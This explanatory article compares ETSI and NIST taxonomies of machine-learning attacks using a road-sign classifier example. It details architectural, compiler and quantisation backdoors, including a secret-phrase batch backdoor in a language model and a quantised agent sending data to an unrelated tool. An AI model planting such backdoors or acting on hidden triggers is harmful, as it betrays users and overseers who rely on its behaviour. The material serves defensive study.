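# Security threat taxonomies for machine learning systems and the role of trusted hardware

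## What a threat taxonomy classifies

A threat taxonomy sorts possible attacks on a system into named categories by stated criteria. Security engineers have long drawn up such taxonomies for networks and ordinary software. Machine learning needs its own categories because a machine learning system gets much of its behaviour from data rather than from a programmer's instructions. An attacker can therefore change what the system does without altering its code, for instance by adding false examples to the training data. The study of these attacks is called adversarial machine learning.

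Most of the field's taxonomies classify attacks by both the security property they violate (confidentiality, integrity or availability) and the stage of the system's lifecycle at which they enter, from data collection to updates of a deployed model. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), a technical report from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), frames the whole problem of securing AI as protecting these three properties throughout the lifecycle.

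### A road-sign classifier

To illustrate the vocabulary, suppose that a supplier makes software that reads road signs for cars. It collects pictures of signs and hires a firm to label each one ("stop", "speed limit 50"). It rents computers from a cloud provider to train a classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories. It then ships the classifier to cars with a special chip for running it, and sends them an update every month.

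The classifier is a machine learning model, which means a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, the weights (or parameters). Training is the search for good weights. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, wrote it as a minimisation:

f* = argmin over f in F of Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here each xᵢ is a training picture and yᵢ its label, F is the set of functions the model could become under different weights, and the loss ℓ measures how far the prediction f(xᵢ) is from the label. Training picks the function with the smallest total loss. In practice, the computer runs through the examples many times and adjusts the weights a little at each step. This method makes sense only if future pictures are statistically similar to the training pictures, an assumption researchers call stationarity. An attacker exploits the model by breaking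 this assumption, either by changing the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) before the minimisation or by giving the trained function inputs unlike any of the training examples.

Inference means running a trained model on new input. The camera supplies a picture, and the model outputs a label while its weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning, as in the supplier's monthly update, resumes training from existing weights on a smaller set of new data, which takes far less computation than starting again. Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers, so developers usually run them on accelerators, which are chips specialised for this arithmetic. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Others are chips with circuits fixed for one purpose (ASICs) and chips whose circuits an engineer can rearrange after manufacture (FPGAs).

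### Assets, vulnerabilities, threats and attacks

Security standards distinguish between assets, threats, vulnerabilities and attacks. In its 2025 method for analysing threats and risks, ETSI defines an asset as anything of value to the organisation, its operations and its continuity. A threat is the "potential cause of an incident that may result in harm", and it involves an asset, a threat agent (the person or thing that could act against it) and a harmful action. A vulnerability is a weakness in an asset combined with a threat that can exploit it. An attack occurs when a threat agent carries out a threat.

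In the road-sign system, the labelled pictures are an asset. The supplier's failure to check the labelling firm's work is a weakness. The threat is that an employee of the firm might label stop signs as speed limits, and this threat makes the weakness a vulnerability. If the employee does so, that is an attack. The risk depends on how likely the attack is and how much harm it would do. The same weakness could also help a saboteur who wanted the classifier to fail on every sign, which is a different threat to the same asset. Because one weakness can expose an asset to more than one threat, a list of a system's weak points cannot replace a taxonomy of threats.

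Any such analysis begins with an inventory of assets. ETSI's December 2025 AI security standard requires one from developers, system operators and data custodians, and it must include the connections between assets. Developers create or adapt the model, system operators deploy or maintain it, and data custodians control permissions for the data and its integrity. The supplier may well fill all three roles, while the driver is an end-user. An inventory for the example might look like this.

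| Asset | Who handles it in the normal course | Who else can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign pictures and labels | Photographers, the labelling firm, the supplier's data staff | Anyone who can alter a sign before a photographer passes, or add pictures to a public collection that the supplier uses |
| Training code and libraries | The supplier's engineers, authors of outside libraries | Anyone who breaks into those authors' accounts |
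| Weights during training | The supplier's engineers | The cloud provider's staff, whose machines hold the weights in memory |
| Monthly update | The supplier's release staff, the carmaker | Anyone who controls the delivery channel |
| Weights in the car | The carmaker, authorised workshops | The car's owner, a thief, a competitor who buys a car |
| Camera input | The driver, by driving | Anyone who can walk up to a road sign |
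| Accelerators in the cloud and the car | Chip designers and factories, the cloud provider, the carmaker | Anyone with physical access, and anyone along the delivery route |

The right-hand column is long because so much of the system lies outside the supplier's premises. ETSI's specification of AI threats (March 2025) uses the term "outsiders" for actors who can influence the system's inputs at any stage, whether through deliberate access or by chance. A pedestrian with a sticker is one example. The connections between rows also matter, because training on damaged pictures damages the weights. ETSI says the effect of malicious data is then extremely difficult to undo without significant retraining, which takes large amounts of reliable data and computing.

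### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

ETSI defines confidentiality as the "assurance that information is accessible only to those authorized to have access". A competitor who buys one of the cars and copies the weights from its chip violates confidentiality, even though the classifier still reads signs correctly.

Integrity is the "assurance of the accuracy and completeness of information and processing methods". Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign so that the classifier reports a speed limit violates the integrity of the result. ETSI gives a similar example from work presented at a computer vision conference in 2018, in which a small change to a traffic sign completely changed how a system interpreted it.

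The sticker is hard to classify. ETSI lists such attacks among the integrity problems of a deployed model, but also writes that they do not require any compromise of the system's own integrity, because the system "simply behaves as it should". Both statements can be true only if integrity covers the output as well as what the machine stores. The weights in the car remain accurate and complete, but the label is still wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an integrity violation by its result: the attacker makes the system perform badly against its intended objectives and produce the predictions that the attacker wants. The sticker clearly fits this definition.

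Availability is the "property of being accessible and usable on demand by an authorized entity". The familiar violation is a flood of requests that brings down a server. An attacker can also make a machine learning system unusable while it remains accessible. If corrupted training data led the classifier to detect stop signs in every shop front, it would still respond promptly, but the carmaker would have to switch it off.

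Integrity and availability therefore overlap. ETSI's threat specification treats inaccurate inferences as a violation of integrity that becomes a loss of availability if the degradation is "significant enough", but it sets no figure for that threshold. It also describes a variant, "reputational compromise", in which the attacker aims to make people stop trusting the system, or AI in general, so that an organisation stops using it. Two careful analysts can classify the same corrupted data set under different properties, and the attacker's purpose is often a better guide to the classification than the error rate.

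### What the attacker knows

Taxonomies also grade attacks by the attacker's knowledge. ETSI defines a zero knowledge attack as one in which the attacker knows the system's inputs and outputs but nothing of its internal design or operation. In a partial knowledge attack, the attacker also has a limited understanding of the internals, and in a full knowledge attack, a complete one. Researchers more often use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box, which correspond closely to ETSI's. Grey-box is the loosest term. Vassilev and colleagues apply it to an attacker who knows the model's architecture but not its weights, one who has the weights but not the training data, and one who only has data similar to the training data. A report of a successful grey-box attack therefore means little unless it specifies which of these it assumes.

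Few real attackers satisfy white-box assumptions, but researchers use them because a defence should be tested against the worst case before anyone relies on it. Black-box attacks are the most practical because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have. Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, in line with standard security practice. They were cautious about relying on secrecy because an attacker who knows the algorithm might need only a few well-chosen probes, whereas one who has no idea what kind of boundary the classifier draws between its categories might need a number proportional to the size of the whole input space.

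An attacker's capability is what they can change or use, which is separate from what they know. Vassilev and colleagues list control of the training data, the model, the source code and the inputs at inference, the ability to submit queries, and any limit on the attacker's control of labels. The clerk at the labelling firm can corrupt the training data while knowing nothing about the model. A researcher with a leaked copy of the weights knows nearly everything about the classifier but controls nothing in the cars.

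A car's owner starts with zero knowledge of the model but can hold pictures in front of the camera and watch the dashboard. Reading the weights out of the accelerator would bring the owner most of the way to full knowledge, and only the chip's resistance to being read prevents this. ETSI notes briefly that a model's confidentiality is vulnerable on untrusted devices. An analyst who labels an attack on the car "black-box" is therefore relying partly on the hardware to keep the weights secret.

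### The 2006 axes and later additions

The classification took its basic shape in the 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues, five computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley. Their running example was an intrusion detection system, a program that watches network traffic and labels each event as normal or as an intrusion. They sorted attacks on its learning component along three axes:

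- Influence: a causative attack alters training by way of the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes or analyses the finished learner.
- Security violation: an integrity attack gets an intrusion classified as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors, in both directions, that the system becomes effectively unusable.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one particular input or a small set of them, an indiscriminate attack any input of a broad class. The authors regarded this axis as a continuous spectrum.

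Experiments by members of the same group, described in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), show how differently attacks in neighbouring cells can work. Spammers who disguise the tell-tale words in a message mount an exploratory integrity attack. The researchers instead attacked the availability of SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores messages by their words, through its training. They sent it emails containing a whole dictionary of ordinary words. After training on these as spam, the filter gave every word in the dictionary a higher spam score and began to filter out legitimate mail. In tests that started from 10,000 messages, half of them spam, the attack was highly effective with only a small percentage of the training set contaminated. In a targeted version, the attacker wants to block one particular email, such as a customer's order to a competitor, and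 fills the attack messages with guesses at its words. The researchers tried this on 200 target emails, with a 50% chance of guessing each word correctly.

Another of their experiments tested a causative integrity attack on a detector of unusual network traffic. The attacker injected extra traffic while the detector was learning what normal looked like, so that it later missed a real denial-of-service attack. When the detector retrained weekly, the attacker could add more traffic gradually. Weekly increases of 5 or 15 percent significantly raised the share of missed attacks within a few weeks. Increases of 1 or 2 percent took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice. The road-sign supplier's monthly updates give an attacker the same kind of repeated opportunity.

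The 2006 scheme's definition of integrity does not fit the road-sign system, because it assumes a harmful class of inputs that the system exists to catch. A road-sign classifier has no such class, and the harm depends on which sign it mistakes for which. NIST's definition, which is based on the attacker's objective, fits better. The 2006 scheme also had no category for theft of information. The 2006 paper noted that attackers might extract facts about a learner's internal state, but treated this mainly as a means to later misclassification. Huang and colleagues made privacy a third kind of violation, in which the attacker uses the system's responses to infer confidential information from the learning process, and acknowledged that the earlier paper had not captured it.

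Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers in this field tend to say "privacy" where traditional security taxonomies say "confidentiality", even when the stolen information is a company's model weights rather than personal data. In its threat specification, ETSI says more plainly that attackers try to make a model "do, learn or reveal the wrong things". The "do" attacks manipulate inputs to a finished model, the "learn" attacks corrupt its data or the model itself, and the "reveal" attacks extract information. Later schemes also divide the influence axis more finely. ETSI distinguishes nine lifecycle stages, while the Berkeley group distinguished only training and everything after it.

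Huang and colleagues also expressed the scheme as a game, which makes its assumptions easy to see. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H, and the attacker chooses two procedures for corrupting data, A(train) and A(eval). H produces a function f from training data contaminated by A(train). The predictions of f on data contaminated by A(eval) are then compared with the true labels. In an exploratory attack, the attacker does not use A(train).

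In this game, the attacker can only change data. The computer is assumed to run H exactly, the memory to return the weights as training left them, and the chip to calculate f(x) correctly. Later taxonomies also allow the attacker to alter weights and source code, but they mostly exclude attacks on the underlying machine. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. ETSI writes that GPU, FPGA and ASIC implementations introduce "an entirely different threat surface" but puts a full analysis of it outside the scope of its report. The hardware is thus treated as part of the trusted base, the components that everyone relies on without further check and whose failure would break the system's security.

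## The lifecycle and the point where an attack enters

ETSI's *Problem Statement* of January 2025, which replaced a 2020 report, divides the life of a machine learning system into nine stages and lists, for each stage, the security properties that machine learning puts at risk. The table shows the stages and properties, with the road-sign system in the last column.

| Stage | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | In the road-sign system |
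|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Data acquisition | – | At risk | – | Photographers take pictures of signs, and a public collection supplies more |
| 2. Data curation | – | At risk | – | The labelling firm labels each picture, and staff remove blurred ones |
| 3. Model design | – | – | – | Engineers choose the network's layers, often from published code |
| 4. Build | – | – | – | Engineers write the software, using outside libraries |
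| 5. Train | At risk | At risk | At risk | Rented computers adjust the weights |
| 6. Test | – | – | At risk | The supplier tries the classifier on pictures it held back |
| 7. Deployment | At risk | At risk | At risk | The chip in the car runs the classifier |
| 8. Results | No entry | No entry | No entry | The car receives a label and acts on it |
| 9. Updates | – | At risk | At risk | The supplier trains on new pictures and sends out new weights |

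In the first two stages, an attack such as the clerk's false labels can damage the data, and so can staff who make careless mistakes while repairing, converting or augmenting the pictures.

ETSI regards training as the most critical stage because it establishes the system's baseline behaviour. An attack at this stage can compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the threat to confidentiality is the least obvious. Suppose a contractor can add pictures to the training set but cannot copy it out. The contractor makes synthetic pictures and labels them so that the labels, read in order, encode information about the real pictures. With ten sign categories, each synthetic picture can carry about three bits. After training, the contractor shows the classifier the same synthetic pictures and reads the information from its answers. An attacker who knows something of the model's internals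 can instead hide stolen data in unused bits of the weights. An attacker can compromise integrity by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Poisoning, the corruption of the data or the learning process, can compromise availability by making the model generally unreliable.

ETSI lists availability as the only concern at the test stage. If the test pictures cover too few situations, inputs that make the classifier fail will go unnoticed until drivers depend on it. In the deployed car, stickers on signs threaten integrity, and someone who can query the model may be able to find out whether a particular picture was in the training set. ETSI names results as a stage but gives it no row in its table, although a wrong label causes harm at that stage, when the car acts on it.

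### The rule behind the empty cells

ETSI considers "only those challenges which are specific to machine learning systems" and leaves out those that any hardware or software could have. A stage can therefore be vulnerable even where its cell is empty. For example, stealing a supplier's hard disks violates confidentiality at the data acquisition stage, but ETSI leaves this out because the same theft could happen at a bank or a hospital.

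Even under this rule, the empty confidentiality cell for data acquisition is hard to defend. A trained model, unlike an ordinary program, can reveal the data that shaped it. When the supplier decides whether to keep pictures that show faces and number plates, it also decides what the classifier could later leak. ETSI lists this kind of leak under training and deployment, where the information gets out. But it lists poisoning under data acquisition, where the bad data gets in, although the harm comes much later. The cell is empty mainly because ETSI classifies integrity attacks mostly by where they enter and confidentiality attacks by where they take effect.

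The test row also looks too sparse. An employee who removes all night-time pictures from the test set can hide a failure from the supplier, which violates the integrity of the test. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) collected 93 threats in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*: 26 from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, 12 from a database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers. They found that attackers most often target testing, inference, training and data collection. This is weak evidence against ETSI's table because a language model assigned the lifecycle stages, and researchers often write "test time" for any use of a model after training. Some attacks on deployed systems may therefore have been counted under testing.

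### Backdoors in the architecture

The rows for model design and build are empty because ETSI sees only generic problems at those stages. Two experiments from 2022 cast doubt on this view.

A network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and the connections between them. Developers often copy an architecture from published code and then train their own weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) hid a backdoor in the architecture itself. They added a connection that carries the original image around the early layers, through a detector with no trainable weights, to a later layer that normally shrinks intermediate results to a fixed size.

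In the simplest version, the detector computes (eᵖ − 1)¹⁰ for each pixel value p, which runs from −1 (black) to 1 (white). A white pixel gives about 224, a mid-grey pixel 0 and a black pixel about 0.01. The final version multiplies a score for white pixels by a similar score for black ones, so the product is large only where both occur close together. The detector therefore sends large numbers to the later layers when a picture has a three-by-three-pixel checkerboard in its corner, and adds almost nothing for ordinary pictures.

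The researchers tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. The backdoored network classified 80.2% of clean pictures correctly, against 81.4% for an unaltered network. When they added the checkerboard, its accuracy fell to 10.0%, the same as guessing. A conventional backdoor, which the network learned from poisoned data, did about as well. The researchers then discarded all the weights and trained the same architectures from scratch to recognise 12 celebrities. This removed the conventional backdoor, but the architectural one still reduced accuracy to chance, and the network identified faces with a checkerboard as Will Smith.

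The attacker could make the network fail but could not choose which wrong answer it gave. The detector needed a direct path from the input towards the output, so Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggested rejecting any architecture that contains such a path, or inspecting it for unusual components.

Later researchers put backdoors in other places and used them for other purposes. *ShadowLogic* (2025) targets the computational graph, a file that lists the operations a model performs and their order. An attacker can use ordinary editing tools to add conditional logic to a graph in ONNX, a common format for exchanging models. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) targets a model that handles both pictures and text, and a chosen piece of text triggers the backdoor. The attacker needs no access to the user's data, prompts or computers. The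 paper assumes that the defender runs standard benchmarks and an ordinary inspection of the downloaded files, so the backdoor only has to stay dormant during these checks.

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor in a model's architecture that lets an attacker target other users of the same model. Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch to make better use of the hardware. The researchers modified Gemma-2b-IT, a small language model from Google, by adding a few operations that copy memory between positions in the batch when one request begins with a secret phrase. The attacker can then read another user's answer or replace it. These two attacks always work once the phrase activates the backdoor. A third variant, which succeeds with high probability, changes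 the model's internal state so that it repeats the victim's question before answering.

This attack enters at model design and violates confidentiality as well as integrity. Küchler and colleagues built a defence that analyses the graph to prove that no information can pass between users in a batch. They ran it on models from the public repository Hugging Face and found more than 200 that accidentally leaked information between users. The cause was dynamic quantisation, a way of rounding numbers during inference. If the rounding scale depends on the largest value in the whole batch, one user's input slightly changes another user's output.

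ETSI's model design row should at least list integrity, with a note that the access route is generic. Copying code from an untrusted source is a risk in any software. But a developer might reasonably expect retraining to remove whatever that source put into the model, and ordinary software has no equivalent of retraining.

### Backdoors from the compiler

Machine learning compilers translate a trained model into instructions for a particular chip and reorganise its calculations to make them faster. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified TVM, a widely used compiler of this kind, so that it added a backdoor to every model it compiled. The training data, architecture and weights remained clean.

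The trigger is a pattern of repetition. In a text, it can be the number of words between successive uses of "and". If the text contains seven such gaps and each can take nine values, a defender who knows the method still has 9⁷ patterns to try, or about 22 bits of uncertainty. The pattern the researchers chose did not occur once in Wikipedia. In a picture, they changed each colour value in a square of ten by ten pixels by one step, too little for a person to see. With three colour channels, this gives 300 bits of uncertainty, far too many possibilities to search. The backdoor worked on every triggered input and did not reduce accuracy on clean ones.

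To see whether a defender could find the backdoor in the compiled program, the researchers examined an infected language model with Ghidra, a tool for analysing compiled code. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000 lines, in a program of several tens of thousands. They concluded that someone who already knows the attack could detect it, but that detection is intractable in general. Adding random noise to each input, or compressing pictures, could disable this version, though they thought a better trigger would survive.

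ImpNet acts on a model that the supplier has already trained and perhaps tested, so it does not fit neatly into ETSI's build stage, which covers writing the software and comes before training. ETSI has no row for preparing a finished model to run on a chip. In the road-sign system, this step falls between the supplier's computers and the car.

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses official, unmodified compilers, so the compiler itself need not be malicious. The attack exploits rounding differences that arise when compilers reorder calculations for speed. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c). In one small example, the compiler turned ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0 into 0.1x + 0.2, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different result when computed.

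Chen and colleagues first measured how much compilation changes a model's behavior in normal use. They gave 100 random inputs to original and compiled versions of several models. The outputs always differed, by at most about one part in a million, but the predicted labels always agreed. They call this agreement on a finite sample observable decision equivalence, and it does not guarantee agreement on other inputs. The researchers then designed models that amplify the tiny difference when a trigger is present. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, the trigger worked every time, while clean inputs kept the same labels. They repeated this on six models, three compilers and two kinds of hardware.

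They also looked for such triggers in 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, none of which were known to have been tampered with, and found them in 31. This is less alarming than it sounds because the search started from inputs on which a model's two leading answers were almost tied, so a tiny change could switch the answer. Still, the result shows that testing a model before compilation is not the same as testing the compiled version.

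An attack specific to the build stage, in ETSI's narrower sense, is to slip innocuous-looking code into the libraries that developers use for training, as Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz describe in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*. The code makes the resulting model less robust. Because it does not steal files or open a connection to the attacker, as malware usually would, a programmer looking for conventional malware might well miss it.

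### Entry and effect

These cases are easier to classify if a taxonomy records the stage where an attack enters separately from the stage where it takes effect. Clifford and colleagues made a more detailed map of this kind, marking 24 points where an attacker could insert a backdoor and 24 where a defender could look for one, from the original data to the chip and the operating system. They found that some backdoors, including their own, can be detected reliably only where the attacker inserts them, so it is also worth recording where a defender should look for each attack.

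| Attack | Where it enters | Where it takes effect | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk labels stop signs as speed limits | Data curation | Deployment | Labels, test results |
| Checkerboard detector in the architecture | Model design | Deployment, when the pattern appears | Network code or graph |
| ImpNet | Compilation, after training | Deployment, when the pattern appears | The compiler's source code |
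| Backdoor that compression activates | Training | Deployment of the compressed model | Tests of the compressed model |
| Sticker on a stop sign | Deployment | Deployment | Camera input |

The separation removes an ambiguity in ETSI's treatment of backdoors, which appear in its discussions of training, deployment and updates. These are often one attack that enters during training and takes effect later, though a reader could count them as three. According to ETSI, poisoning requires action only in training, while a backdoor also requires a trigger at inference. A defender who cannot inspect the training data may therefore still be able to block the trigger, for instance by filtering inputs.

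Separating the point where an attack enters from the point where it takes effect also shows who can prevent it. When a mislabelled stop sign causes an accident, the driver is present, but only the labelling firm and the supplier could have corrected the label.

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, uses only two learning stages, training and deployment. These separate an attacker who changes what the model learns from one who exploits a trained model. Two stages are also easier to apply consistently, since few analysts would disagree about which one a sticker attack belongs to. But they cannot show whether the attacker got in through the photographer, the labelling firm or the cloud provider. ImpNet fits neither stage well, because learning has ended and nobody is using the model yet. Updates are also hard to place, because the supplier trains the next version while the cars still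 run the current one.

### Updates and the loop

An update repeats most of the earlier stages. Each month the supplier collects new pictures, pays for labels, resumes training from the existing weights, tests the result and sends it out. If θ(t) stands for the weights in month t and D(t) for that month's new data, then

θ(t+1) = Train(θ(t), D(t))

An attack can enter through the new data or arrive with the old weights. If the cars also send back pictures that were difficult for their classifiers, then D(t) depends on θ(t), and a damaged classifier influences which pictures are used to train the next version. The lifecycle is therefore a loop, and an account of an attack should name the version as well as the stage. A backdoor that enters in March's training may take effect in June. Training from scratch would avoid reusing the old weights but would leave an architectural backdoor in place,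 and an infected compiler would add its backdoor again every month.

Some systems learn directly from their users, which shortens the path from an attacker's input to the model. ETSI describes a 2016 chatbot that internet trolls manipulated into posting highly offensive messages within hours of its launch. ETSI discusses the case under bias and is reluctant to call it a cybersecurity problem. But if the trolls' messages changed what the chatbot had learned, this was an integrity attack that entered after deployment, through an interface open to everyone. If cars uploaded pictures for training automatically, someone could use printed images to attack the road-sign classifier in much the same way.

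Fine-tuning by another company adds a second party who can do harm. ETSI notes that a malicious fine-tuner may need only a few training examples to change a model's behaviour. The company that published the original model can also harm the one that adapts it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested a scenario in which an attacker publishes a classifier trained on 19,829 pictures of German road signs, and a victim fine-tunes it on 3,158 pictures of Belgian signs in ten matching categories. A backdoor written into the weights by hand disappeared after one pass through the Belgian data, one learned from poisoned data faded slowly, and one built into the model's architecture remained. Fine-tuning is therefore an unreliable way to remove backdoors from a downloaded model, since the user does not know which kind it might contain.

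### Behaviour that appears after compression

Developers often compress a model before shipping it. Quantisation, the most common method, stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. The car's chip might need this because its memory is small. The compressed model usually behaves almost like the original, and developers may test only the original.

An attacker can exploit the rounding because many different full-precision weights round to the same compressed value. The attacker first finds compressed weights that behave badly, then searches among the full-precision weights that round to them for a set that behaves well. *ReQOR* (2026) defines a quantiser Q that turns the published weights θ_F into θ_Q = Q(θ_F), where the model is harmless with θ_F but harmful with θ_Q. Quantisation itself triggers the harmful behaviour, so the input needs no trigger. The compressed model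 may insert advertising or other content into its answers, refuse innocent requests, or comply with dangerous requests that the original model refuses.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) presents a practical attack on GGUF, a popular format for compressed language models. It assumes an attacker who controls both the training data and the training procedure, such as the publisher of a model. The attacker does not have to control the compression, because a user who downloads the model and compresses it with uncompromised software unknowingly completes the attack.

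An attack on an AI agent, a model that can call other programs, may cause an unwanted action as well as a bad answer. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent to calculate the return on a $1,000 investment. At 16-bit precision, the agent called only the right calculator in all ten runs. The 4-bit version also submitted data to an unrelated diagnostic tool in all ten runs, whether or not the request included a trigger phrase. The contrast between the two versions is clear, although the runs used a setting that removes most randomness, so they provide much less evidence than ten independent trials would.

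*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that a test at the original precision never triggers this behaviour. The supplier should therefore test the compressed classifier, ideally on the same type of chip the car uses. This helps only if the test includes inputs that reveal the problem. ReQOR proposes a repair for defenders who do not know what to look for. It uses ordinary inputs to observe how quantisation changes the model's internal calculations, then tries to correct those changes.

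Some developers have quantised models in the hope that rounding would destroy a backdoor already in the weights. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested this on backdoors that AI agents had written directly into models for pictures and text. Across the models tested, quantisation either left the backdoor intact or ruined the model. In Google's PaliGemma, the backdoor still worked on 96% of triggered inputs after compression to 4 bits. At 8 bits it stopped working, but only 39% of the model's answers to clean inputs still matched those of the unedited model.

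### What two versions reveal

ETSI's update row has no confidentiality entry. Yet an update can expose the new data to anyone who can query the model before and after it. The simplest possible model shows why. Suppose that a system publishes only the average of n numbers, mₙ, and then adds one more number x. Anyone who knows n and has seen both averages can calculate the new number exactly:

x = (n + 1)mₙ₊₁ − n·mₙ

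The second average alone would reveal almost nothing about x if n is large.

Neural networks do not allow such an exact calculation, but attackers can train another model to approximate it. *Updates-Leak* (2019) sends the same inputs to a model before and after an update and feeds the differences in its outputs to a second network. When the update used a single picture, the second network could reconstruct it. For larger updates, the method could reconstruct individual examples and estimate how many examples of each label the new data contained. A competitor with one of the cars might use this method to learn which signs the supplier had recently added, and so where it planned to sell next.

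Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, worked out the best possible attack on a sequence of averages and showed that seeing the sequence gives the attacker more power than seeing only the last version. The useful information is in the versions immediately before and after the target was added. Their attacks on trained neural networks followed the same pattern and beat methods that ignored the sequence.

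An attacker may not see every version of a model. *Timing is Everything* (2026) describes an attack that tries to establish when a record entered or left the training data, and tests it with only half of the versions, chosen at random. The attack achieved an F1 score of 73% for finding the time of a change and 65% for finding the period during which the record was in use. F1 combines the share of the attacker's claims that are right with the share of true cases found. Missing versions reduce the score because a record can be added and removed between two observations. Deleting a person's data at their request also creates a difference that an attacker can look for. Confidentiality belongs in the update row of ETSI's table, which was published five years after this line of research began.

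### Rollback

An attacker who cannot alter an update may still be able to undo it. Suppose the supplier discovers that a particular sticker fools the classifier and fixes this in the May version. Someone who reinstalls the April version in a car brings the weakness back using only genuine files.

The mechanism is familiar from data storage. *Rollbaccine* (2025) describes computers that check the integrity of stored data but keep the information for these checks on the same disk. An attacker can crash the system, replace both the data and the matching check information with older copies, and restart it. The restarted program cannot distinguish this from an ordinary crash. If the disk also held a count of failed password attempts, the attacker could reset the count and guess without limit.

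Old file formats can have the same effect in machine learning software. Keras, a library for building neural networks, introduced a safe mode to stop model files from running hidden code when a user opens them. Oligo Security's *TensorFlow Keras Downgrade Attack* reports that the new version ignored this setting for files in the older H5 format, so an attacker could bypass the protection by using that format. The company created a malicious H5 file and opened it with the newest software, which ran the code.

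A rollback violates freshness, the assurance that a device is not using an outdated version. Cursa's online course *Secure Model Packaging, Delivery, and On-Device Updates* lists freshness beside authenticity and integrity as a goal for models on phones and other devices. A rollback fits awkwardly into ETSI's definitions because the old weights are accurate and complete, even though the supplier no longer wants them in use.

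### Model signing

Model signing is the main technical response to tampering between stages. The publisher computes a hash of each file in the model, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It then lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a secret key. The recipient checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format in which one signature covers the weights, the configuration and any other files together, so an attacker cannot combine genuine parts of different models.

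*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), reports that NVIDIA has signed every model published in its main catalogue since March 2025. The guide advises publishers to sign as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the model before its release. Users should check the signature immediately before loading the model into memory. Fine-tuning and quantisation change the files, so each new version needs a new signature.

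A valid signature proves who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. It would stop a criminal who replaces the monthly update on its way to the cars, but not the mislabelling clerk, because the supplier would sign the damaged classifier in good faith. A malicious publisher can also sign a model whose bad behaviour appears only after quantisation, and every check will succeed. The signature on April's update remains valid in May, so the car must separately refuse any version older than the one it already has. As Clifford and colleagues point out, trusting a signature still means trusting the signer's whole supply chain, including its compiler.

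Some of these gaps could narrow if signatures recorded how a model was made. In the Open Source Security Foundation's July 2026 interview *Signing the Future*, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, describes plans for a single file that holds many signed statements about a model. One statement might certify that model B is a quantised copy of model A, and another might give a test result. The present format allows only one statement per file, so a model with a long history would need tens of files. The group had not settled on a replacement. One proposal put each statement on a separate line, but an attacker could delete a line.

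Such records would let the carmaker trace a faulty update to the data and earlier version it came from, and withdraw every other model with the same origins. The records would still depend on each company in the chain making honest statements, and on a chip in the car carrying out the final check correctly.

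## Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning means corrupting what a model learns so that it later behaves as an attacker wishes. For example, a clerk who labels stop signs as speed limit signs poisons the road-sign classifier trained on those labels. ETSI and NIST agree on cases like this, but they classify other attacks differently and define "model poisoning" differently.

### Two definitions

According to ETSI, an attacker poisons a model, normally during training, so that the deployed version fails on certain inputs or learns behaviour its designer did not intend. ETSI divides these attacks by what the attacker corrupts:

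- Data set poisoning: the attacker slips false or wrongly labelled examples into the data during collection or curation.
- Algorithm poisoning: the attacker interferes with the learning procedure.
- Model poisoning: the attacker replaces the deployed model with a different one, much as an intruder might replace any other file.

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as an attack on the training stage and classify it mainly by effect. Availability poisoning makes the model worse on nearly all inputs. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning does so on any input that contains a trigger. NIST also distinguishes attackers who control the labels of their examples from those who do not. It uses "model poisoning" to mean direct tampering with the model's weights and lists this attack under several identifiers.

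| What the attacker does | ETSI's term | NIST's term |
|---|---|---|
| Adds mislabelled pictures to the training set | Data set poisoning | Data poisoning |
| Sends a corrupted update in federated learning | Algorithm poisoning | Model poisoning |
| Edits trained weights to add a hidden behaviour | Backdoor attack | Model poisoning |
| Swaps the deployed model for another | Model poisoning | No exact match; the nearest is supply-chain model poisoning |

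The two meanings require different defences. A signature check detects a swapped file, but not a corrupted update from a participant authorised to send one.

### Malicious updates in federated learning

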